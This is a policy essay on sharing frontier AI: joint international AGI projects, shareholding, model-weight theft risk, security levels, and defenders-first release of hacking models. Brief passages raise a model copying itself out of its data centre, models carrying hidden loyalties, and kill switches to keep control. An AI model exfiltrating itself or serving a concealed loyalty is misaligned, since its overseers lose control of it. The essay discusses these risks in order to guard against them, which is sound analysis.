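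China obtained no American model and no better chips. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced one that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". The two sides are discussing an exchange of information, such as accident warnings and testing methods. This is much less than allies receive, but it may be more reliable, because neither side gives up an advantage by warning the other about a dangerous accident and both would suffer if the warnings stopped.

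### How much depends on eighteen days

A country that uses a model hosted in the United States should now assume that it could lose access within hours, without notice, and for reasons unrelated to its own actions. Britain and Australia had no dispute with the United States in June. They lost access because of a report about one company's safeguards, so closer relations with Washington would not have prevented it.

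This weakens Forethought's idea that foreign governments could use American models to expose a power grab in Washington. The June order took one letter to one company, and no other department had to approve it. A president could use the same procedure to deprive allied investigators of their best tool, citing national security as Lutnick did. Nobody used it for that purpose in June, and a court might block an obvious abuse, but the investigators would probably lose several important days first.

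The quick reversal is more encouraging, but it may have happened only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The order therefore also hurt American companies, which gave Anthropic's many customers at home a reason to want it lifted. A bipartisan group of House members demanded answers from Lutnick, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the harm to its developers in Canada. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners, who would then have fewer people in Washington arguing for them.

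The June episode is also weak evidence of how much harm a long interruption would do. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it. Most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had used the week before. A health service that had relied on one model for five years, and had let go of the staff who used to do the work, would be much worse off after eighteen days without it. The episode also doesn't show how Washington would behave in a serious dispute with an ally, when it might cut off access deliberately and for months.

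A formal agreement might have made a difference. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to resolve disputes over access before they cause more friction. Such a group could not have stopped Lutnick, but an obligation to consult would at least have given Brussels time to ask whether a ban on foreigners was the right response to a jailbreak. Justen goes further, suggesting a deposit that the United States would forfeit. Neither idea has been tried, so what happened in June is evidence only against relying on informal access.

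In the meantime, a government can reduce its exposure without giving up American models. It can use them early to repair its networks, keep a weaker model running on its own machines, and train its staff to use that model. The weaker model would have to come from outside the American services, and for now many of the strongest candidates are Chinese.

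## The case for jointly owned and pooled AI projects

A government that rents its AI from an American company is badly placed to check that company or the United States. If it objects to something Washington does, Washington can end the service, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. Some researchers conclude that other states need a share in the project that builds frontier AI, or a model of their own. A share could give them a vote before anyone trains or releases a model, while their own model would keep working if the American one stopped.

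Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, describes a coalition project called "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The name refers to the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the large AI and chip companies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow only one institution in the world to build advanced AI. Abecassis and colleagues propose a project that excludes both the United States and China.

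| Design | Members | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies as founders; others, including China, can buy in | Members vote by share of ownership; the US has 52% | Each founder holds a part | They need permission for large training runs |
| US-led allied partnership | The US, democratic allies and companies, but not China | The US, after consulting the others | The US, perhaps with copies for licensed users abroad | They can continue, but get the best chips later |
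| MAGIC | Any country that signs, perhaps with the US and China leading | No voting rule proposed | One isolated facility | The law forbids training above a set amount of compute |
| Middle-power partnership | Countries with AI resources, without the US or China | The founders would choose a system | The founders would choose | No restrictions |

### What a vote would be worth

Four of MacAskill's proposed founders (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with the United States. The others, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply things that chipmakers can't do without. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

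The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the last 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting limits on the values the company trains into it. The United States would need five other founders on its side, and any four founders could block it. The others could never overrule the United States, since they would have only 48% of the votes between them.

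This constraint could be weaker than it looks, because companies may buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The requirement for the founders' agreement would then be the only restraint on it, and the draft treaty that Forethought published with the proposal omits that requirement. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight, but an ally should insist on restoring the requirement.

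Belfield thinks the United States would probably refuse to give its allies formal votes. He considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding, but each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. His model is closer to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the costs and get different levels of access.

The allies' power would come from what they could withhold. The Netherlands has the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan has the chip factories, and Canada and France have plenty of cheap electricity. Belfield doubts that the Asian allies would use this power, since they depend on the United States for their defence. His doubt gets some support from June 2026, when European governments protested losing Fable 5 but several joined Pax Silica while the model was still unavailable.

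Even without a vote, a partner would get information that a customer doesn't. Belfield expects that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and what data it will use. With that notice, an ally could at least object before the model existed.

Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee managers who can act quickly, because long searches for consensus have slowed earlier joint projects. They leave the voting system to the founders. This gap is tolerable in a partnership that competes with other developers, since a dissatisfied member could leave and buy AI elsewhere, but it is more serious in MAGIC, whose members would have no other supplier.

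### Stopping the host from taking the model

A vote does not stop a country from seizing a data centre on its own soil, so MacAskill would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

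Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing to split the key among the nine founders. The project would hide the key as one point on a random curve and give each founder a different point. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

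This would protect a stored copy better than one in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so American troops who seized a working data centre might get a usable model. MacAskill proposes a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. He admits in a footnote that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this, and mentions a milder version from his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. But then the United States could lose every foreign data centre and still have half the computing power, which may be all it needs.

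Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them. This might keep out Chinese spies, but it wouldn't protect the allies from the United States. They would be safer if licensed companies or public agencies in each country received the weights of the finished model, which is one of his options for distributing it. A copy in Canada, for example, would keep working after a dispute with the US government. Belfield compares this option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations, with inspectors watching.

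Under MAGIC, the model would stay in a heavily guarded facility in a politically neutral place, with no internet connection. A neutral host might have less reason than the US government to seize the model, but it would probably also be less able to stop a great power from seizing it.

### Who benefits, and who has to stop

MacAskill's project would pay members profits in proportion to their investment and let them buy advanced chips. Countries outside it could also benefit if they didn't attack members or train very large models without permission. They would get a share of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

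The project would divide half of the 10% reserved for well-behaved countries equally among them, and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal part would give each about 0.026% of the project. This could be a lot of money for a small country if AGI earned trillions, but it would not give the country influence, because a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

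Developers would at first need permission for training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, which Belfield estimates is about 50 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Above that threshold, they would have to accept oversight to show that their models were not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth doing to give the developers enough of a lead to slow down when the work became dangerous.

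Belfield's proposal would get a similar result through chip purchases instead of a ban. The partnership would promise to buy the next generation of chips before factories made them, then build a cluster and train one model as a trial. If that went well, it would repeat the process with each new generation, roughly every one to two years. Eventually, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a period. Other companies could then buy the older chips and still train models, but not the largest ones. All members of the partnership would benefit, the United States most.

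Hausenloy and colleagues propose the strictest version, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Signatories would order cloud companies to refuse large training runs and would cut off chip supplies to countries that didn't join. MAGIC would try to build a provably safe system about as capable as GPT-4 before attempting anything stronger, and would stop if it failed. Its first products would probably be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which all members could share because information costs almost nothing to copy.

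"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" (2023) concedes that a limit on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. The paper also sets aside whether governments would agree to the plan. The plan has become harder to carry out since 2023, because anyone can now download models far better than GPT-4 and no treaty could recall those copies.

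### Could middle powers build a frontier model alone?

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI:

| Route | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No: the supplier can deny service or change the licence | Yes: low cost at first, but high continuing dependence |
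| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind, and security rules could widen the gap | Partly: less foreign dependence, but not none | Yes: low direct cost |
| Support national champions | Partly: behind the frontier, with fragmented efforts | Partly: may need substantial foreign ownership | No: expensive, and each country duplicates the infrastructure |
| Join a multinational partnership | Yes: through pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes: through joint control, guaranteed access and stronger domestic industries | Yes: members share costs and gain from scale |

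They adapted the table from one by the Public AI Network and added the partnership themselves. The partnership is the only route with a yes in every column, but also the only one nobody has tried. The table also makes open models look somewhat worse than they do now, since Epoch AI put their average lag at about four months in 2026.

Whether the answer to the first question about the partnership is "yes" depends mostly on compute. In October 2025, by the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI was using 22 times as much compute that December. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch covered, had nearly eight times as much as those G7 countries. The blueprint's count missed a lot of hardware, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the count would have to be wrong by a very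 large factor to change the conclusion.

Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Half a million new chips might match or exceed what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, since a newer chip can do more than an H100. But they would arrive up to two years later and be split across five sites, which can slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites, although the slowdown may differ for a large model.

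The budget also looks small. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, which by the blueprint's projections would buy the hardware for about one leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading companies may take on several such projects in a year.

Their estimates of training costs could also be far too low. They start from about $480 million for a leading training run in 2025, excluding salaries, and multiply by 2.4 each year. But they note that Amodei had expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year. Their growth rate would give about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could probably raise $38 billion, but it is hard to imagine them raising $1 trillion.

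The United States and China already spend far more on AI than the middle powers. The blueprint cites forecasts that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. The middle powers did not catch up in 2026, when the American share of new AI computing power rose again.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership doesn't need to match this spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier while spending much less, and the partnership could look for better algorithms or specialise in AI reliable enough for hospitals and governments. But China also has many excellent engineers, and its best public model still trailed the best American one by a wide margin in November 2026. A new partnership with less compute than China would probably do no better for several years.

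The blueprint's argument about talent has a similar weakness. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 were born or now work outside the United States and China. Those 87 include people who were born in Europe or India and now work in California. They might come home for an inspiring, well-paid project, but the figure doesn't show that they would.

The partnership would still depend on chips from American companies, at least at first. Abecassis and colleagues assume that sales will continue, but the export rule of November 2026 makes that less certain. Chips already delivered would keep working, though, so owning chips is much better than renting a model.

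For these reasons, a partnership is unlikely to produce a frontier model soon, but it could be worthwhile without one. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to give members better data, trained staff and more influence in negotiations, though they think only a competitive model would free them from dependency or weakness. That standard seems too strict, because a government that had just lost its American service would find a jointly owned model very useful, even one a year out of date. The government could use it to keep hospitals and offices running, but might not be able to detect a cyberattack planned with the newest American system.

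### Several governments, one developer

A middle-power partnership would add an AI developer, while the other three designs would probably reduce the number of developers, possibly to one. Those three designs share control among states by concentrating AI development, an arrangement that Forethought's coup report considers especially dangerous.

MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly on AGI, because developers without close rivals could pause for a few months when progress became dangerously fast. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be less likely than a single country to misuse that monopoly, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than one leader picked at random. His voting rules weaken this second argument, because they let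 the American president, rather than the median leader, make most decisions.

MacAskill himself has many doubts about a joint project. It could be bureaucratic enough to fall behind its rivals, or incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. It would involve more people who could leak secrets. He also worries that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* supports this worry. It considers a private company less likely to become a de facto world government than a government project or an international consortium, because even a company with the best AI has to obey a state with an army, while a consortium of governments would have several armies of its own.

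He has since become more hesitant, as he explains in a footnote. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, because their customers want it solved. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. According to the interview summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought studied the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal.

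Belfield admits that his plan could take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He expects less experimentation and worries that everyone would depend on a single approach to training. In the plan's defence, he argues that rising costs are already pushing smaller developers out. He ranks an allied project above private and national ones on five of seven qualities, including resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

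Despite rising costs, the United States alone still had five leading AI developers in late 2026, and they could check one another. If a joint project hired a single company, nine governments might all receive models with the same hidden loyalty, and their kill switches would not help if nobody knew about it.

One fix would be to hire two or three companies and keep their training teams separate. MacAskill's plan allows this but does not require it, and Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership. Each laboratory would have less compute, and the project would have more sites to guard. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because otherwise only the project's own staff could check its work at the frontier.

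The proposals contain other safeguards. MacAskill would forbid the project from building AI loyal to any one country or person. His treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came sooner. Belfield wants oversight by Congress and the courts, and strong protection for whistleblowers.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes into more detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, though she writes about a project run by the US government alone and takes no position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what the AI may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. The people who estimate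 the risk of catastrophe would be separate from those who manage it. The project would also plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

A joint project could borrow most of this and improve on it. If several countries appointed the board, an American president could not simply replace its members. But the countries' representatives would normally come from their governments, and none of the four designs gives a vote to a parliament or an opposition party. A prime minister could gain a share in the world's most capable AI while his parliament learned little about it. Parliaments would have the most influence when they ratified the treaty, and could make regular reports a condition of their consent.

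### Buying shares instead

A state can also buy shares in some AI developers, which requires no treaty. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, develops this into an alternative to joint projects. One or more private companies would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could invest in them. The country where a company is based would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom says the status quo already roughly resembles this model, and he doesn't propose it with great confidence.

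His main argument is that property law already exists and many powerful people depend on it. If investors in dozens of countries owned part of an AI company, a president who tried to nationalise it would have to fight all of them. Private investors could pay for the work, and nobody would have to wait years for a treaty.

Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The national project scores about 0.96, even if all Americans have equal stakes. Global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92 by a rough estimate, which is an improvement but still far from a wide distribution of power.

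A shareholder's voting power can also differ from its ownership stake. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, others ten, and a special class for founders and other key parties carries a thousand. If the founders held 1% of all shares in that special class and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But he notes that a few people already hold the controlling stakes in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet. A foreign government could own a fifth of such a company, the upper limit he suggests for one country, and still be outvoted on every decision.

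Shareholders in a public company can normally read its accounts, vote on directors, sue over some kinds of misconduct, and sell their shares. They might catch a chief executive who misuses company money, or press the board about safety. Bostrom thinks that if the company has a legal duty to serve the public, a foreign government might also sue it in an American court for neglecting that duty.

None of this lets a shareholder examine a model's training or see what a president has asked it to do. AI companies avoid going public partly because they would have to disclose sensitive information, so Bostrom suggests that regulators could waive some disclosure rules, or that companies could list in places such as the Cayman Islands. That might persuade more companies to sell shares to the public, but shareholders might then learn less than usual, which would make them a weaker check.

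Shareholders also can't overrule the host government. The United States could block a product, ban its export, or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information, as it does with defence companies. A Japanese fund with shares in Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running in Tokyo in June 2026. Bostrom suggests protecting investors by putting some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

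He also describes a shared kill switch that would let data centres in the United States run only while enough countries sent them coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, shutting the data centres down would take at least six countries, so no small country would have a veto on its own. The scheme would need the US government's consent, so it would lack much of the speed and simplicity that make shares attractive.

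Shareholders may not want to restrain the company, because they make money when it grows more powerful. Bostrom sees this as an advantage, since it gives them a reason to defend the company against a government that wants to seize it. But it also gives them a reason to stay quiet if the company is close to a monopoly on AGI. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several, but several would be much better for getting shareholders to act as a check. An investor who owned shares in all of them would have less to lose when one company exposed another.

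## The case for keeping the most dangerous capabilities in few hands

Sharing advanced AI makes it harder for one holder to dominate the others, but some capabilities could let a single holder kill a great many people before the others could respond. The main advocates of restriction don't deny that concentrated power is dangerous, but they worry that a terrorist group could get hold of a model that can design a pathogen, and that every extra recipient makes this a little more likely.

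### When one user is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls people who would do this even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

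A technology's danger depends on how easy it is to use as well as how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead use the year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. This is why advocates of restriction talk so much about pathogens.

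Bostrom doesn't expect much from changing people's motives. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a single user of the worst technologies could cause a catastrophe. Limiting access to the tools could do more. For instance, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely watched companies instead of owning the machines to make it, which is roughly monitored access applied to biology.

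The argument is much stronger against publishing a model than against sharing it with governments. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. A dangerous model with 100 million users would reach about 100 of them. If thirty institutions each let 1,000 employees use it, the chance that at least one employee belonged to the residual would be about 3%, and background checks could lower it. The larger worry is that someone will steal the model from one of the institutions.

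Restriction also fails for some technologies. No government could confiscate all the world's glass, and other scientists may rediscover a secret, so Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. His general remedy is close surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance, which would concentrate a lot of power. He sets aside the drawbacks of this remedy and leaves open whether the world is so vulnerable.

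### Terrorists, rival states and the American lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

Supporters of tight control think engineered pathogens favour the attacker, because a germ copies itself while doctors are still looking for a treatment. In hacking, whether the attacker has the advantage depends on the target. Google updates its Chrome browser often, so an AI model that finds flaws can help keep it safe. A water company may run software for decades without updating it, because it can't stop the pumps or because the developer has gone out of business. The same model would probably do the water company more harm than good.

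In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had little expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could provide such groups with the expertise they lack. They note that by early 2025 some models without safeguards outscored experts on many virology tests. But a good test score doesn't prove that a model can guide an amateur through laboratory work, so it's unclear from these results how close the danger is.

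To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose, among other measures, an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Scientists could still use such a model through a service that checks who they are. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such measures would not stop misuse forever, but they would give governments time to strengthen power and water systems and stockpile protective equipment.

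Officials who defend the American lead usually worry more about China. David Sacks was talking about a rival state when he warned that "every month counts", and much of the worry behind the June order against Anthropic was reportedly about a rival state too. Their best argument is that a lead gives the United States time to test a new model, and to repair the software it can break, before a hostile government has the same tool. If Chinese spies stole a copy from an ally's data centre, that lead could end overnight.

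These views differ on how bad it would be for China to have the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They even want the United States to encourage China to guard its chips, as it helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

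*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. It argues that China could see the site by satellite and would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance. So a person can support very tight control of dangerous models and still want more than one country to have frontier AI.

### What each extra copy adds

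If each holder of a model's weights has the same yearly chance, p, of having them stolen, and the thefts are independent, then the chance of at least one theft in a year among n holders is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, that chance is 2% with one holder, about 18% with ten and about 45% with thirty.

| Holders | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
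| 3 | 1.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% | 79% |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of theft from any developer. For thirty holders to be as safe as one holder with a 2% yearly chance of theft, each would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,500. The risk grows with time as much as with the number of holders. At 2% a year each, ten holders who keep their copies for five years have about a 64% chance of at least one theft.

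Some holders would be less careful than others. If nine had a 1% chance and the tenth had a 20% chance, the total would be about 27%, compared with under 9% without the tenth. A skilled attacker will also look for the weakest holder, so the simple formula underestimates the risk.

Assuming independence also makes the estimate too pessimistic. If all ten holders used the same security software, one flaw might expose them all at once. The chance of at least one theft would then be closer to 2% than to 18%. Losing ten copies is not much worse than losing one, because a thief needs only one.

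A government that regrets sharing the weights can't easily undo it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a holder has deleted every copy. If a developer gave the weights to a limited group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly prove it. Barnett adds that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

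Stealing a model spares the thief the large cost of training it, and the stolen model is cheap to run. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

However, stealing a closed model may put a thief only a few months ahead of people who wait for a free download, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. This weakens the case for guarding general skills such as planning or writing. It has less effect on the case for guarding pathogen-related skills if developers keep those skills out of the models they publish, because theft would then be one of the few ways for an amateur to get them.

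Monitored access changes the risk calculation because it doesn't require copying the weights. If thirty parliaments have accounts with one developer, there is still one holder, and the chance of losing the weights stays near 2%. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI giving this reason in October 2023 for offering outsiders its most capable models only through a service, while the weights stay at OpenAI and Microsoft. Somebody may use an account without permission, but they get only the model's answers, and the operator can close the account once it notices.

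### How well developers guard their models

RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. At the first level, a developer can stop amateurs at most. At the third, it can stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, and at the fifth it can withstand a state that makes stealing its models a priority.

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers had nearly finished the second level and were moving to the third (Thiergart, 2025). A few might have begun on the fourth, and some were much lower. She based this on her own dealings with companies that don't publish such details, and they may have improved since. Thiergart co-leads a group that aimed to give American developers the option of the fifth level within three years, so they may still lack that option even if the group is on schedule.

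2% a year therefore looks low for a developer that a capable state has decided to steal from. Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible, because it could take years and many of the best researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals who would have to leave. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that keeps out well-funded terrorists.

Governments have practice at keeping secrets, but they don't always succeed. Bostrom notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, although he thinks the Soviet Union would have built its bomb within another year or two without them. Many proposed recipients of frontier AI, such as courts and parliamentary committees, have far less experience at keeping secrets than a nuclear laboratory, so they would be poor places to keep model weights even if their staff were completely trustworthy.

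RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to selected outsiders. Neither leak caused a catastrophe, but both models were far less capable than those of 2026.

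The best-known case of unauthorised use involves Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model. A small group gained access through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that one member worked for a contractor and that the group still had access when the story came out. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the claim and had found no evidence of harm to its core systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

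There is no report that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. If the contractor had held a copy, Anthropic might not have been able to do that. But an operator can cut off only the people it notices, and this group used one of the most closely restricted models in the world for days or weeks before the public heard about it.

A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by training another model to imitate its answers. Monitored access doesn't prevent this, and each new account is another possible source of answers. American developers have reportedly made such copying harder, which is one reason for the forecast that open models will fall further behind. If the forecast is right, imitation had been helping open models keep up.

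The techniques that improve AI systems are harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways someone could obtain such techniques. A few can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas a large model's weights take up so much storage that a developer has some chance of noticing the transfer. This is a particular problem for joint projects, because their engineers would return to several countries knowing the methods.

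Thiergart wants developers to treat advanced AI as a new kind of insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself out of the data centre. If a model might do this, giving it to a second holder adds a second place from which it could escape. Monitored access again has the advantage of keeping the model in one place.

### The risk from the holder

None of this security protects against the people who legitimately control the model. It could keep out Chinese spies and still not stop a chief executive from using the model in a coup. Forethought wants safeguards that work even against a company's senior executives, who might otherwise use a version without guardrails.

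Forethought compares the risk of proliferation with the risk of a coup, and the arithmetic above, which covers only theft, can be extended to include both. Going from one holder to ten raises the yearly chance of theft by about 16 percentage points. If a theft and a seizure of power would be equally bad, sharing makes sense only if it cuts the yearly chance of a seizure by more than 16 points. Few people think a democratic leader is that likely to seize power. But for anyone who thinks a seizure would be ten times as bad as a theft, perhaps because it might be permanent, a cut of just over 1.6 points would be enough.

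Having three holders adds only about four percentage points to the risk of theft, and two independent rivals may be enough to expose abuse by the third. So even someone who distrusts governments has little reason to want thirty copies. If the rivals can act as a check using only monitored accounts, the added risk of theft is even smaller.

Reasonable people will disagree about how much to trust the holder, since this is not a technical question. An American official may consider the US government a safe guardian of a hacking model. A Brazilian official has less reason to, and an American from the opposition party may have changed her mind since the last election. The answer should also depend on the capability. A president with sole access to a pathogen-designing model can threaten mass murder, but that threat is of limited use for quietly taking over a country. Sole access to the best AI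 political strategist or hacking tool would help far more.

Most sides agree that few people should have the ability to make dangerous pathogens, perhaps because a parliament doesn't need a recipe for a plague to check a president. Giving it one would create a danger and do almost nothing to limit the president's power. Forethought wants to share strategic tools widely, but not weapons skills. Hendrycks and colleagues would let verified virologists use those skills, which would still mean more than one holder, though a small group. Both would presumably accept oversight by people who can see how the capability is used without having it themselves.

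Barnett and Forethought agree much less about AI that can do AI research. Barnett considers such a model catastrophically dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone directly, because it could help build one that would. He would rather nobody trained it until governments could control what followed. If someone builds it anyway, Forethought's advice to let auditors use it seems better, because auditors may need it to find a secret loyalty.

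### Defenders first

A developer can give a dangerous cyber capability first to the people who protect important systems, rather than keeping it secret or releasing it openly. These defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the tool, and the developer then widens access. This works if the head start is longer than the time it takes to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes everywhere.

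Developers have limited access to dangerous capabilities on a fairly large scale since April 2026. Project Glasswing is the main example, and OpenAI's Daybreak is similar. The June executive order also allows for a stage of limited access before wider release. Glasswing's partners have found thousands of flaws, which is a good start, but a flaw persists until every user has installed the fix. Until then, a published fix can even help attackers, as Epoch AI showed in an experiment with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

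The head start also looks short. Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If Mythos Preview follows that pattern, anyone could download a similar model by October or November 2026. The first group got access on the first day, but the power and water companies that joined in June would have had about five months at most before then. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such systems as going unpatched for years.

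A browser maker can probably finish its repairs in five months, but a water company with thirty-year-old pumps would need much longer. The company could still use the time to disconnect what it can't repair and to practise running the plant by hand. Next time, governments could help by bringing in such companies first, instead of two months after the initial partners.

It is also hard to say who counts as a defender. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and early access to a hacking model helps it do both. Its director also decides which models fall under the executive order. To a foreign government, or to an opposition party that fears surveillance, defenders-first release may therefore look a lot like exclusive access for a few months.

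## The case for open release

Whoever chooses which recipients to trust with a dangerous model gains power over everyone else. The developer can avoid that choice by publishing the weights. A court, an opposition party, a small island state and the president's office can then all download the same file on the same day. Open release reaches more people than any other form of sharing and is the hardest to reverse.

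### No gatekeeper and no off switch

The June 2026 cut-off gave defenders of open models their best example. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, uses it in a letter introducing the nonprofit's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A supplier can withdraw a closed model instantly, but nobody can stop a customer from running an open model on its own machines. Krikorian also praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers, then published the weights, data and training code.

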